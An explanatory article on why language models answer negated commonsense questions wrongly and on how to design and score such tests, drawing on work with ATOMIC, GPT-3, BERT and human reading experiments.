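# Why language models fail negated commonsense questions, and how to test for it

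## What a negated commonsense question asks

Commonsense questions are about everyday life, such as what people use a net for or how someone feels after a compliment. A negated commonsense question asks for something that does not hold. Rezaei and Reformat (2023), in *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models*, describe a person, PersonX, who wears red and white clothes and is going down a stranger's chimney. The obvious answer to "Who can PersonX be?" is Santa Claus, while the answer to "Who can PersonX not be?" is anybody else. They asked an early version of ChatGPT the negated question three times, and one reply was "It is likely that PersonX is Santa Claus".

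Newer models still make this kind of mistake. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that each of eight models repeated its original answer in more than a third of cases, though the questions were factual, logical and visual rather than commonsense. The size of the gap for commonsense questions depends a good deal on how testers write the questions and score the replies. Prompting and further training can both narrow it.

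### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given a prompt, the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To turn the logits into probabilities, the program raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. It then picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. It can take the most probable token each time or draw one at random according to the probabilities. Random drawing probably explains why ChatGPT gave three different replies to the same question about the chimney.

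A model's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their logits. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, write this difference as Δ(P; a, b), the logit of answer a minus the logit of answer b after the prompt P. The probability of a divided by the probability of b is *e* to the power of Δ.

A wrong answer to a negated question does not show, by itself, that the model ignored the negation. Suppose that after "What can be a curved yellow fruit?" the token "banana" has a logit of 9 and "apple" a logit of 5, which makes banana about 55 times as probable as apple. If inserting "not" lowers banana's logit to 8 and raises apple's to 7, banana becomes less than three times as probable as apple. The "not" has had a large effect, but a model that picks the most probable token still answers "banana".

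Users can also change the model's answer by changing only the prompt. A few-shot prompt shows the model several solved examples before the question, and the model tends to continue the pattern. A chain of thought is reasoning that the model writes out before its answer. The model predicts each token from the text before it, including its own reasoning, so an intermediate conclusion can change the final one. One of Rezaei and Reformat's examples asks what PersonY does not feel after PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation. The written reasoning starts with what PersonY does feel, which is happy and appreciated. It then negates those feelings because the question says "does not", and ends with sad, alone and rejected as the answer.

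### Commonsense triples

Researchers who build such tests seldom make up every question by hand. They start from a collection of commonsense triples, pieces of everyday knowledge stored as a head, a relation and a tail, such as (lion, located at, savanna). Leaving out the tail and asking for it gives an affirmative question: "Where do lions live?" Negating the relation gives the negated question: "Where do lions not live?" The two together form a question pair. (Rezaei and Reformat call the first a "standard" question and the second a "negated complementary" one.)

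Two collections supply most of the triples. One is *ATOMIC* (Sap, Le Bras and colleagues, 2018), whose heads are about 24,000 everyday events. Nine relations connect each event to its likely causes and effects and to the character of the person involved. The relation oReact, for instance, gives the reaction of other people, as in (PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, oReact, flattered). Crowdworkers wrote the tails in their own words, which produced some 877,000 triples. Other workers checked a random subset and judged about 86% of the tails valid, so even the stored answers to affirmative questions are not all reliable.

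ConceptNet is older and deals mainly with words and objects. *ConceptNet 5.5* (Speer, Chin and Havasi, 2016) describes a version with 36 core relations, including UsedFor, as in (car, UsedFor, driving). Volunteers and players of online games contributed much of its everyday knowledge, but most of its 21 million links come from Wiktionary and concern vocabulary. *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020* (Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2020) selected 172,000 English triples from ConceptNet, leaving out synonyms and other dictionary knowledge, and combined them with an extended ATOMIC. The result, ATOMIC-2020, has 1.33 million triples and 23 relations.

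These collections are overwhelmingly affirmative. *I'm Not Mad* (Jiang, Bosselut and colleagues, 2021) reports that only 2.1% of the events in ATOMIC and about 3% of the examples in ConceptNet contain a negation. So a triple comes with at least one correct answer to its affirmative question, but usually none to the negated one. A tester therefore needs a rule for deciding which answers to accept.

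### Which answers are correct

The definition that Rezaei and Reformat used for their test of the language model GPT-3 rests on elementary set theory. Let U be the set of all possible answers. V is the set of valid answers, meaning those that fit the scenario and are the kind of thing the question asks for. A is the set of correct answers to the affirmative question, and A' is its complement, everything in U that is not in A. The correct answers to the negated question are

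NC = V ∩ A' = {x | x ∈ V and x ∉ A}

or, in words, the valid answers that would be wrong for the affirmative question.

Their worked example is the triple (a curved yellow fruit, CanBe, banana), which is only an illustration because ATOMIC-2020 has no CanBe relation. The affirmative question is "What can be a curved yellow fruit?" and the negated one is "What cannot be a curved yellow fruit?" Banana is in A, so it is a wrong answer to the negated question. Apple is in NC because it is a fruit, and so in V, but is not in A. Chair is not in A either, but it is still a wrong answer because the question is about fruit, which puts chair outside V.

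A correct answer to a negated question must therefore differ from the affirmative answer and still be the right kind of answer. Yoon and colleagues apply the same two requirements to factual questions: for "What is not the capital of Spain?" a model has to avoid "Madrid" and still name a city, such as Paris. In their tests, models mostly failed the first requirement. When they did change their answer, the new one usually belonged to the right category.

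The second demand excludes some logically correct answers, such as "a chair" for something that cannot be a curved yellow fruit, because in conversation a negation suggests that some related alternative holds. *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives* (Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues, 2017) compares "it is a wolf" and "it is a screwdriver" as continuations of "This is not a dog". If "not a dog" meant everything outside the set of dogs, the two would be equally natural, but "it is a wolf" is plainly more natural.

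This supports having a set V, but it also shows that V has no sharp boundary. A tarantula is a less plausible alternative to a dog than a wolf is, but a more plausible one than a screwdriver. Context can also move the boundary. Kruszewski and colleagues imagine a vision test in which a patient must tell pictures of boys from pictures of submarines. In that test, "This is not a boy" does suggest a submarine. The formula treats membership in V as yes or no, so for most questions a person has to decide where to set the boundary.

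A causes a different difficulty because the stored tail is seldom its only member. A ripe plantain is also a curved yellow fruit, so "plantain" is a wrong answer to the negated question even though the triple lists only "banana". ATOMIC-2020 places bread in a basket or a pantry, so a tester who assumed bread is not found anywhere else would wrongly accept "a bakery". Comparing a reply with the stored tail catches the crudest error, repeating that tail, but cannot establish that the reply belongs to NC.

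Testers also have to decide how to score replies such as "not a banana". These replies are true and in a sense avoid the affirmative answer, but they name no particular fruit. Rezaei and Reformat count them as incorrect. In another of its three replies about the chimney, ChatGPT similarly answered that PersonX was likely not Santa Claus, then described Santa Claus in the rest of the sentence. A more lenient rule would accept that reply, so two testers could report different scores for identical output.

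### Why the strongest association fails

Suppose a model answered every question with the word most strongly associated with the words in the question. "Curved", "yellow" and "fruit" all favour "banana", which is the right answer to the affirmative question. The negated question contains the same three words, so the model would answer "banana" again.

The word "not" cannot correct this by adding an association of its own, because it can attach to any concept and the answers it favours depend on what it modifies. Zhou and colleagues explain the difficulty by contrast with a factual prompt, "The Colosseum is in the country of". "Colosseum" and "country" each independently make "Italy" more likely, and adding up their contributions is enough to find the answer. To complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a model must first combine "not" with "amphibian" into something that favours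 mammals or birds. If it only follows the associations of "amphibian", it will produce "frog". One output that Zhou and colleagues observed was the statement that an animal that cannot fly is a bird.

Training text probably makes such associations stronger, because writers tend not to mention what is obviously not the case (reporting bias). A model can often answer the affirmative question by association alone, so a correct answer is rather weak evidence that it used the relation. The question pair is a stricter test because the two questions have the same head and differ only in the negation.

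### Head, relation or tail

So far the "not" has always applied to the relation. It can also apply to the head or the tail, and each choice gives a different task. The invitation example shows all three.

| Part negated | Wording | Fitting response |
|---|---|---|
| None | PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation. What does PersonY feel? | Happy |
| Head | PersonX does not accept PersonY's invitation. What does PersonY feel? | Disappointed |
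| Relation | PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation. What does PersonY not feel? | Rejected |
| Tail | PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation. PersonY feels not happy. | A judgement that the statement is implausible |

Negating the head changes the situation, but the question about it is still an ordinary affirmative one. Jiang and colleagues built ANION, a large collection of inferences for negated events such as "X doesn't wear a mask". The set formula doesn't work for these questions, because an inference from the original event may still hold after the event is negated. For example, someone who puts a potato in the oven presumably wants to make dinner, but so may someone who doesn't. The negated event would hardly be worth mentioning unless something else happened instead, and the potato may well have gone into the microwave.

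Wang, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Commonsense Knowledge with Negation*, negated the head, the tail or both in triples from ATOMIC, and two annotators labelled a benchmark of 7,200 triples as valid, invalid or ambiguous. Of the 1,800 original triples, 26% were ambiguous. Negating the tail left that share almost unchanged, at 28%, and made 66% of the triples invalid. Negating the head raised the ambiguous share to 48%. It is therefore harder to tell whether a model has answered a question with a negated head wrongly, and scores on such questions are weak evidence of how well it handles negated relations.

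A program that generates the questions can easily put the negation in the wrong place. The head of an ATOMIC triple usually contains a verb, so a program that attaches "not" to the first verb will negate the head, for example by turning "accepts" into "does not accept". Yoon and colleagues met a similar problem in logical reasoning questions with two relations, such as "Who influenced the field of work of Vail Thorne?" They first identified the relation that directly involves the answer, here "influenced", and negated only it.

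Negating the relation is harder to distinguish from negating the tail, and the difference sometimes depends on how the words are grouped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) contrasts "You cannot go" with "You can [not go]". The first means that going is not possible, and the second means that staying is possible. Similarly, "a bird cannot fly" is false of most birds, while "a bird can [not fly]" is true of any bird that can stay on the ground.

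Ordinary usage blurs the distinction for verbs of wanting and believing. People normally take "I don't want to go" to mean "I want not to go", a shift that linguists call neg-raising. The listener assumes that the speaker either wants to go or wants not to go, so denying the first leaves only the second. This affects commonsense tests because ATOMIC has relations for what people want. In one of its triples, PersonX calls the police and wants to explain everything to them. If a question asks what PersonX does not want to do, "water the plants" can be correct by the set definition, since it is something a person might want to do and the caller has no such wish at that moment. A reader who hears the stronger meaning will expect something the caller wishes to avoid, such as being cut off, and may mark "water the plants" as wrong.

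## How GPT-3 was tested on ten commonsense relations

Rezaei and Reformat built their test from 100 triples in ATOMIC-2020 and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-3. When GPT-3 had an ordinary few-shot prompt, annotators accepted 88.7% of its answers to the affirmative questions and 78.7% of those to the negated ones. A longer prompt, which led GPT-3 through the affirmative question first, removed the difference.

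The name GPT-3 is slightly misleading here. The version tested, text-davinci-002, is a 175-billion-parameter model from 2022 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, this training used demonstrations written by people and model outputs rated 7 out of 7. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service deprecated models* lists the model under GPT-3.5.

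### From triples to question pairs

Rezaei and Reformat used ten of the 23 relations in ATOMIC-2020 and wrote two fixed templates for each. In the relation names, "x" refers to PersonX and "o" to other people, whom the templates call PersonY. When the head is an event, it comes before the question as its own sentence. In the last three rows, the head is part of the question, with an example (a baker or bread) filled in.

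| Relation | Affirmative question | Negated question |
|---|---|---|
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do? | What does PersonX not want to do? |
| xReact | What does PersonX feel about it? | What does PersonX not feel about it? |
| oWant | What does PersonY want to do? | What does PersonY not want to do? |
| HinderedBy | What can hinder/obstruct it? | What cannot hinder/obstruct it? |
| isBefore | What happens before it? | What does not happen before it? |
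| isAfter | What happens after it? | What does not happen after it? |
| HasSubEvent | What will you do while: [head]? | What you will not do while: [head] |
| CapableOf | What is a baker capable of? | What is a baker not capable of? |
| Desires | What does a baker desire to do? | What does a baker not desire to do? |
| AtLocation | Where is the bread located? | Where is the bread not located? |

For example, the negated xWant question for the head "PersonX runs out of steam" is "PersonX runs out of steam. What does PersonX not want to do?"

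Two of the templates appear to be reversed. In ATOMIC-2020, running out of steam "isBefore" hitting the showers, so the head comes first and the tail second. But the isBefore template is worded to elicit events that happen before the head, such as exercising in the gym, which ATOMIC-2020 stores under isAfter. This probably did little harm, because people judged the answers. A tester who compared the answers with the stored tails would have marked good ones wrong.

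Rezaei and Reformat also do not say whether the 100 triples they drew at random included the same number from each relation. If so, each relation had only ten triples. If they drew in proportion to the relation sizes that Hwang and colleagues report, about 82 would have come from xWant, HinderedBy, oWant and xReact, and Desires might well have had none. Rezaei and Reformat give no scores by relation, so the result is best read as an average over an unknown mix of relations.

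### Collecting and rating the answers

The few-shot prompt contained five solved questions without any reasoning. GPT-3 then gave three answers to each new question. There were 100 triples with two questions each, so each prompting method produced 600 answers, half of them to negated questions.

They set the temperature to 0.7, and raised it to 1.0 if GPT-3 gave no answer. The program divides every logit by the temperature before it computes the probabilities, so a value below 1 makes the most likely token even more likely. In the earlier banana example, "not" reduced banana's logit lead over apple to 1. Banana is then 2.7 times as probable as apple at a temperature of 1, and 4.2 times as probable at 0.7. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the model repeat the affirmative answer more often when that answer keeps a narrow lead, as it does here, and less often when it has just lost the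 lead.

A program extracted the answers and rewrote each as a statement for the annotators, whom Rezaei and Reformat recruited through the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. One statement read "PersonX sends PersonY to the showers. PersonX will not be amused." Nine annotators rated each answer, which comes to 5,400 ratings per method. They chose among five options:

1. makes sense
2. sometimes makes sense
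3. does not make sense, or is incorrect
4. the two parts are unrelated, or there is not enough information to judge
5. unfamiliar to the annotator

The first two options counted as correct and the next two as incorrect. The instructions told annotators to choose the fourth option for vague answers such as "not fireman" and for random words that did not fit the scenario. They also warned annotators, partly in capitals, to watch for "cannot" and "do not". The warning was sensible because an annotator who overlooks the "not" will reject a good answer to a negated question and accept one repeated from the affirmative question.

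To check that the annotators agreed, Rezaei and Reformat used Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed among the ratings and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings had been assigned by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. They required at least 0.667 but do not report the value they obtained, nor what they did with answers that fell short, if there were any.

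They also do not explain how they combined nine ratings into one verdict. The few-shot prompt's scores suggest that each answer received a single verdict, because they correspond to whole numbers of answers, 266 out of 300 for the affirmative questions and 236 out of 300 for the negated ones.

GPT-3 made 34 errors on affirmative questions and 64 on negated ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. Rezaei and Reformat do not sort the 64 errors by type. In some, GPT-3 presumably repeated the affirmative answer, but others may have been vague replies or words of the wrong kind, so the ten-point gap does not measure how often GPT-3 ignored the "not".

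### The chain-of-thought prompt

Their improved prompt began with a general explanation of negation and an instruction to pay special attention to the word "not". It then gave the same five questions as the few-shot prompt, each now solved in five steps. The steps below are for the question of what PersonY does not feel after PersonX accepts PersonY's invitation.

| Step | Content in the example |
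|---|---|
| 1. State the affirmative question | First work out what PersonY does feel |
| 2. Reason about it | PersonY accepts PersonX's invitation and so intends to come to PersonX's event |
| 3. Answer it | PersonY feels happy and appreciated |
| 4. Apply the negation | "Does not" calls for negating happiness and appreciation |
| 5. Answer the negated question | Sad; alone; rejected |

The second step mistakenly has PersonY accept the invitation, whereas in the question PersonX accepts it. The conclusion still holds because both people are likely to be pleased. The example also concerns PersonY's feelings, which belong to oReact, a relation that is not one of the ten tested.

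More importantly, the example shows GPT-3 how to negate the affirmative feelings and arrive at something close to their opposites, such as "sad". The set definition would equally allow "jealous", since it is a feeling that PersonY has no obvious reason to have. Opposites are a safer choice because annotators will rarely think that someone whose invitation has just been accepted feels rejected. Part of the method's success may therefore come from steering GPT-3 towards answers that are easy to accept. That would still be an improvement for a user, but it would help less with AtLocation, since most places have no opposite.

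Rezaei and Reformat then used GPT-3 to filter its own answers. They gave it each question and answer, with instructions and five sample judgements, and asked whether the answer was correct. They discarded the answers it judged incorrect.

To see which parts mattered, they removed some of them and scored the negated questions again, a procedure called an ablation.

| Method | Accuracy on negated questions |
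|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 78.7% |
| With reasoning about the affirmative question (step 2) | 86.0% |
| With the negation logic as well (steps 1, 3 and 4) | 89.0% |
| With the self-check filter as well | 89.8% |

The number of correct answers rose from 236 to 258 with the reasoning about the affirmative question, and by nine more with the negation logic. GPT-3 may mainly have needed to recall the ordinary situation before it could negate it. But Rezaei and Reformat do not say which versions of the prompt included the general explanation of negation. If the second version had it and the few-shot prompt did not, the explanation could account for part of the first gain. They also added the parts in only one order, so they did not measure the effect of the negation logic without the reasoning.

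The last 0.8 points come from the filter, which raises accuracy by removing answers but cannot correct them. Unlike the other three scores in the table, 89.8% does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 300, which is consistent with a smaller total. For example, discarding five answers, three of them wrong, would produce this score. Rezaei and Reformat do not report how many answers the filter removed. Testers who use a filter should report this number, because a strict filter can produce a high score while leaving many questions unanswered.

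The corresponding method for affirmative questions, which used reasoning and a similar filter but no negation logic, scored 88.1%. Rezaei and Reformat take the drop from 88.7% to mean that chain of thought harms affirmative answers. The 0.6-point difference is about two answers in 300, which seems to me far too few to establish harm.

With these methods, GPT-3 did slightly better on the negated questions than on the affirmative ones, so it could evidently produce acceptable answers to negated questions when the prompt guided it. But the two kinds of question used different prompts, so anyone applying the method would first have to detect which questions contain a negation.

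### How the design could have moved the gap

Rezaei and Reformat chose the ten relations because GPT-3 had done worst on them in a first trial of negated questions. This probably made the gap larger than it would have been across all 23 relations. If the gap was ten points on the chosen relations and two on the other thirteen, for example, the average over all 23, counting each relation equally, would be about 5.5 points. The bias may be smaller than that, because GPT-3 can do badly on negated questions about a relation that is simply hard, in which case its affirmative score will be low too. The 78.7% was measured on relations selected for difficulty, so it is weak evidence about negated commonsense questions in general.

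Counting "sometimes makes sense" as correct raised both scores and could have either widened or narrowed the gap between them. For example, someone who has run out of steam sometimes wants to eat and sometimes does not, so "eat" can be correct for both the affirmative and the negated question, even though the set definition allows no overlap. GPT-3 could therefore get credit for repeating an affirmative answer to the negated question, which would make the gap look smaller.

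The same rule also raises the affirmative score, possibly by more than the negated score. Hwang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate ATOMIC-2020 triples on a similar scale. Most of the accepted triples about social interaction, the category that includes xWant, xReact and oWant, were rated only "sometimes" or "likely" true. If 40% of GPT-3's affirmative answers and 20% of its negated ones had depended on the lenient option, a strict rule would have given 48.7% and 58.7%, and the negated questions would have looked easier than the affirmative ones. These shares are invented. Rezaei and Reformat do not publish the real ones, so readers cannot rule out such a reversal from the paper alone.

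Marking vague answers wrong lowers the score on negated questions and widens the gap. A model is unlikely to answer "Who can PersonX be?" with "not a fireman", but it may well give that reply to the negated question. A report of the gap should therefore state how many errors came from vague answers.

The test also had no human comparison. Hwang and colleagues' ratings provide a rough one, because people wrote most of the rated triples. Crowdworkers accepted an average of 93% of the stored triples across the ten relations, so GPT-3's 88.7% on affirmative questions was already fairly close to the rate for human-written answers. ATOMIC-2020 also has one negated relation, NotDesires, and crowdworkers accepted 98.5% of its triples, against 96.9% for Desires, which suggests that people can write negated answers that others accept. The comparison favors people, though, because contributors could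 choose easy cases, such as doctors not desiring a malpractice suit, while GPT-3 had to answer for whichever head the sample contained.

All the questions were in English, and it is hard to guess how the gap between ordinary and negated questions would change in another language. Some languages mark negation with a separate word, some with a change to the verb and some with two words. A more conspicuous marking might narrow the gap. A model that has seen less text in a language may do worse on both kinds of question, which could leave the gap unchanged.

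The restriction to one model matters more. The models that Yoon and colleagues tested on other kinds of question repeated between 37% and 71% of their originally correct answers, depending on the model. If commonsense questions produce a similar spread, another model from 2022 could have shown a much larger gap than text-davinci-002, or hardly any. Even models sold under the name GPT-3 differed. Hwang and colleagues tested the original version with five examples per relation, and crowdworkers accepted 73.0% of its affirmative answers, though that study used more relations and different annotators.

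Rezaei and Reformat tested only one other model, ChatGPT, and only by asking it the chimney question three times. Researchers can no longer repeat the full test on the original model, text-davinci-002, through OpenAI's public service. OpenAI announced in *GPT-4 API general availability* that the model would be unavailable from 4 January 2024.

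## Checking that a negated question has an agreed answer

Under the few-shot prompt, GPT-3 gave 64 answers to negated questions that annotators rejected. The questions themselves may have caused some of these failures. For example, a tester might start from the statement "If PersonX takes a picture, then PersonX wants to take a nap" and ask what PersonX does not want to do. If a model replies "take a nap", nobody can say whether it is wrong. Rezaei and Reformat measured agreement only on the answers, after GPT-3 had produced them. Testers can find doubtful questions earlier by having people judge the underlying triples before running any model.

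### What people made of 7,200 triples

Wang and colleagues drew the 1,800 original triples for their benchmark equally from ATOMIC's nine relations. Their two annotators, a graduate student and a person with a PhD, labelled a triple valid if it always agrees with common sense and invalid if it always conflicts with it. They labelled it ambiguous if its truth depends on circumstances or if its head has no real connection with its tail. "If the sun is not shining, then it is daytime" is ambiguous for the first reason, because it is true under heavy cloud and false at night. The example of the picture and the nap is ambiguous for the second.

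| Version of the triple | Valid | Invalid | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 2.3% | 26.2% |
| Tail negated | 6.5% | 65.8% | 27.7% |
| Head negated | 6.3% | 45.7% | 48.0% |
| Both negated | 45.1% | 5.6% | 49.3% |

Most of the ambiguity found after negating the tail was probably there before the negation. When the head was already negated, negating the tail added hardly any more ambiguity.

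The annotators judged statements, not questions, but their judgments can also indicate whether the stored tail is a wrong answer to a negated question. For example, the annotation guidelines class "If PersonX takes a picture, then PersonX wants to not look at the picture" as invalid, so "look at the picture" is a wrong answer to the question of what PersonX does not want to do. By this reasoning, a model that repeated the stored tail for all 1,800 triples would be clearly wrong 1,184 times. A tester would have weak grounds for counting the repetition as an error in the other 616 cases (34%).

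That 34% is only a rough guide. It is too high in one respect, because the guidelines also class "If PersonX opens the window, then PersonX wants to breathe" as ambiguous. Opening the window has little to do with breathing, but "breathe" is still plainly a wrong answer to what PersonX does not want to do. The figures also apply poorly to the relation for what a person needs, because "PersonX needs to not hurry" means PersonX must not hurry, while "PersonX does not need to hurry" means hurrying is optional.

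Testers can reduce the problem by discarding every triple whose original version is not valid, which would leave 1,287 of the 1,800. Wang and colleagues do not report how many of these became invalid when they negated the tail. Based on their totals, the number is between 671 and 1,184 (52% to 92%), probably towards the upper end because an unrelated head and tail stay unrelated after negation. Testers still need to check the negated version separately.

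The labels are not fully certain. Wang and colleagues report annotator agreement of 0.62, without naming the coefficient or explaining how they settled disagreements. If it is one of the usual chance-corrected coefficients, and both annotators used the three labels in about the same proportions as the final data, they gave the same label to roughly 75% of the triples. The benchmark would fall below Rezaei and Reformat's minimum of 0.667, although the two figures may be different coefficients. A tester who wants only secure items should keep those that the annotators independently labelled the same way.

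### Language models as judges

Labelling thousands of triples by hand is slow, so Wang and colleagues tried using language models with few-shot prompts. GPT-4o matched the human label for 54% of the triples and Claude Sonnet 4 for 56%. Answering "ambiguous" every time would have matched 38%, and the two human labellers probably agreed with each other about 75% of the time.

The type of error matters more than the total. When Claude Sonnet 4 called a triple valid, it was right 83% of the time, but it recognised only 38% of the valid triples. Its "invalid" labels were right only 51% of the time, and GPT-4o's 54%. An "invalid" label on a tail-negated triple would confirm that the stored tail is a wrong answer, so neither model could safely select test items. Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, for this task. It reached 64% overall, and 79% of its "invalid"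 labels were right, which was good enough for them to use it to build training data.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4 from 2025, and newer models may well judge better. In 2026, Yoon and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to screen 126,756 question pairs. Their results show which wording faults a tester should look for, but not how well the model would judge everyday knowledge, because the questions were factual, logical and visual.

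Yoon and colleagues wrote each question with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means". The model checked whether each negated question was grammatical, whether it was clear what the negation applied to, and whether the negation covered the whole original proposition. It rejected 17% of the pairs, nearly all of them on the third check. "Never" caused 84% of the failures on that check because it changes the period a question covers. "What is never the capital of India?" seems to cover all of history, while "What is not the capital of India?" covers the present. If each form made up a quarter of the pairs, about 57% of the questions with "never" failed the third check, against 3.5% of the rest.

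Three of the researchers then judged 240 of the questions themselves. All three found the negation clear in 237, whereas GPT-5.6 Luna rejected as unclear at least 20 questions that most of them had accepted. An overly strict judge discards some good questions but does little harm to the test. The researchers were unanimous in only 77% of cases on whether the negation covered the whole proposition.

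A question can pass all these checks and still lack an agreed answer. Yoon and colleagues asked whether readers can tell what a question means, while Wang and colleagues asked whether the statement behind it is true. The question "What does PersonX not want to do?" is clear, but it may be uncertain whether "take a nap" answers it.

A negated question can have many right answers and still be sound. "What is not the capital of Spain?" has thousands, and GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed not to count that as ambiguity. But trouble arises when the affirmative question has several right answers, as with the bread that could be in a basket or a pantry. For one of their sources, a set of puzzles about fictional people, Yoon and colleagues therefore kept only questions with a single correct affirmative answer. That rule would eliminate most commonsense questions, so anyone testing commonsense will usually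 have to collect more affirmative answers instead.

### The dispute over BERT

Researchers were already arguing about what makes a negated item fair when the leading models were much simpler. BERT, which Google released in 2018, predicts missing words in sentences. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) inserted negations into thousands of such sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ..." and "Birds cannot ..." with "fly", and gave the word a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence.

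This well-known example was not typical. On 2,996 sentences from ConceptNet, the larger version of BERT kept the same first choice in 31% of cases, and an older model, ELMo, did so in 64%. These figures include sentences that the model had already completed wrongly, so they are not answer change rates. A changed answer could also still be wrong.

The rest of BERT's ranking gives better evidence that it made little use of the "not". For each sentence, Kassner and Schütze compared how BERT ranked the possible words with and without the negation. On ConceptNet, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.89, where 1 means an identical order. They also compared BERT's rankings for pairs of affirmative sentences with different answers, such as the birthplaces of Einstein and Newton. In most of their data sets, these rankings were significantly less alike than the rankings with and without "not".

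In *What BERT is not* (2019), Ettinger tested category membership with sentences such as "A robin is not a ...", where "tree" makes the sentence true and "bird" makes it false. According to *Beyond Distributional Hypothesis* (2022), Ettinger found that models are insensitive to negation when they complete sentences. Kassner and Schütze point out, however, that Ettinger's two sets contained only 72 and 16 sentences.

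Gubelmann and Handschuh replied in 2022 that such sentences mix two abilities. To complete "Birds cannot ...", a model needs to know facts about birds as well as what "cannot" means. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) describes their test as putting an affirmative or negated context sentence before the sentence with the gap. For example, an item might say that Maria does not like swimming, then leave a gap where she chooses an activity for the afternoon. The context gives the negation a purpose and supplies everything the model needs. Gubelmann and Handschuh found that sensitivity to negation varied between models. *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* built on their method and still found many limitations.

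The objection weakens part of the case against BERT, because a bare sentence with a missing word is a poor way to ask for a negated fact. Many words would make "Birds cannot ..." true, and very little text continues it with any particular one. BERT also had no way to decline to answer, which Kassner and Schütze themselves call a key problem. For "The capital of X is not ...", its top choices included "listed" and "known", which they accepted as natural continuations even though neither is a city.

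Missing context may explain why no correct word stood out, but it does not make "fly" a good answer. The rise in the probability of "fly" still suggests that BERT was following the word's association with birds. Kassner and Schütze's results are good evidence of how BERT completed isolated sentences, but weaker evidence that it could not use negation at all. Gubelmann and Handschuh's results show that some models of that generation could use negation when the context supplied the facts.

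Neither design is enough for commonsense questions. A test that supplies all the relevant facts no longer measures commonsense knowledge, but without any of them, a tester cannot tell whether a wrong answer comes from missing knowledge or from a failure to use the "not". Asking the affirmative version of the question as well helps, because a correct answer to it suggests that the model had the relevant knowledge.

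### Negation is not effortless for people

Some of Ettinger's sentences came from a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues, who measured the N400 in people. The N400 is a change in the brain's electrical activity that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is harder to fit into the meaning. *Dogs Cannot Bark* recounts that "tree" produced a larger N400 than "bird" after "A robin is not a", although "tree" makes the sentence true. This early response followed the association between robins and birds, much as BERT's completions did. However, people who show it can still judge the sentence correctly a moment later, so the N400 should not be counted as their answer.

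Psychologists had studied the difficulty of processing negation before that. In 1972 Clark and Chase proposed that people first represent a sentence without its negation and then revise the result, which would take extra time. *Exploring Modality Switching Effects in Negated Sentences* reports that many later experiments found people read or verify negated sentences more slowly. People also often respond more slowly to true negative sentences than to false ones. *The Role of Predictability During Negation Processing in Truth-Value Judgment Tasks* describes this pattern even in a study where participants only had to say whether a sentence had mentioned the objects in a picture.

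The odd sentences in these experiments may cause part of the difficulty. People normally deny things that someone might have believed, and nobody believes that a robin is a tree. *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) compared natural negations with unnatural ones. "With proper equipment, scuba-diving isn't very dangerous" is natural because diving sounds risky. "Bulletproof vests aren't very dangerous" is equally true but strange to say. Students rated both kinds of sentence from 1 to 5.

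| True negated sentences | Truth | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 4.52 | 3.90 |
| Unnatural | 4.77 | 1.93 |

The researchers then recorded the brain activity of 24 other students as they read. In natural negated sentences, false words produced a larger N400 than true ones, just as in affirmative sentences. Unnatural negated sentences produced no reliable difference. Nieuwland and Kuperberg conclude that negation is not inherently harder to process at this stage of reading, but they do not rule out a two-step process in some circumstances. The dispute is still open. *Informative Use of Negation* reports that "not" had no effect on the N400 even in a word-learning task in which the negation was highly informative.

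The ratings are more useful than the brain recordings for writing test questions. People agreed that the unnatural sentences were true, and were if anything slightly more certain of them. So an odd question such as "Where do lions not live?" can have an agreed answer and need not be rejected just for being odd. However, the ratings overstate how reliably people would judge unfiltered sentences, because Nieuwland and Kuperberg had first removed sentences that raters misjudged on average or that more than two raters skipped. A commonsense test drawn straight from ATOMIC has not been filtered this way.

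These experiments show that negation often takes extra effort, but none measured how often people give an acceptable answer to an open negated question. Testers should therefore not assume that human accuracy is 100%. A few people should answer the same questions as the model, in the same format and without time pressure.

### Negation, contradiction and paraphrase

Annotators also need to know that the negation of a statement is true exactly when the statement is false. Two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true, but both may be false. For example, "born in Italy" contradicts "born in France", but the person may have been born in Peru. Likewise, "PersonY feels sad" contradicts "PersonY feels happy", but PersonY may feel neither, so replacing "not happy" with "sad" changes the question.

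So, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Thunder-NUBench*, built a test of this distinction. A model reads a sentence and picks its negation from four options. The wrong options are a contradiction, a paraphrase and a "local" negation, which negates only part of the sentence. The options for "He submitted the report and attended the meeting" could look like this:

| Option | Example | Relation to the original |
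|---|---|---|
| Negation | He did not submit the report or did not attend the meeting. | True exactly when the original is false |
| Local negation | He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting. | Cannot both be true, but can both be false |
| Contradiction | He spent the whole day asleep. | Cannot both be true, but can both be false |
| Paraphrase | He handed in the report and was at the meeting. | True whenever the original is true |

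Other local negations are compatible with the original sentence. "The man who owns the car is my neighbor" and "The man who does not own the car is my neighbor" can both be true if both men live nearby.

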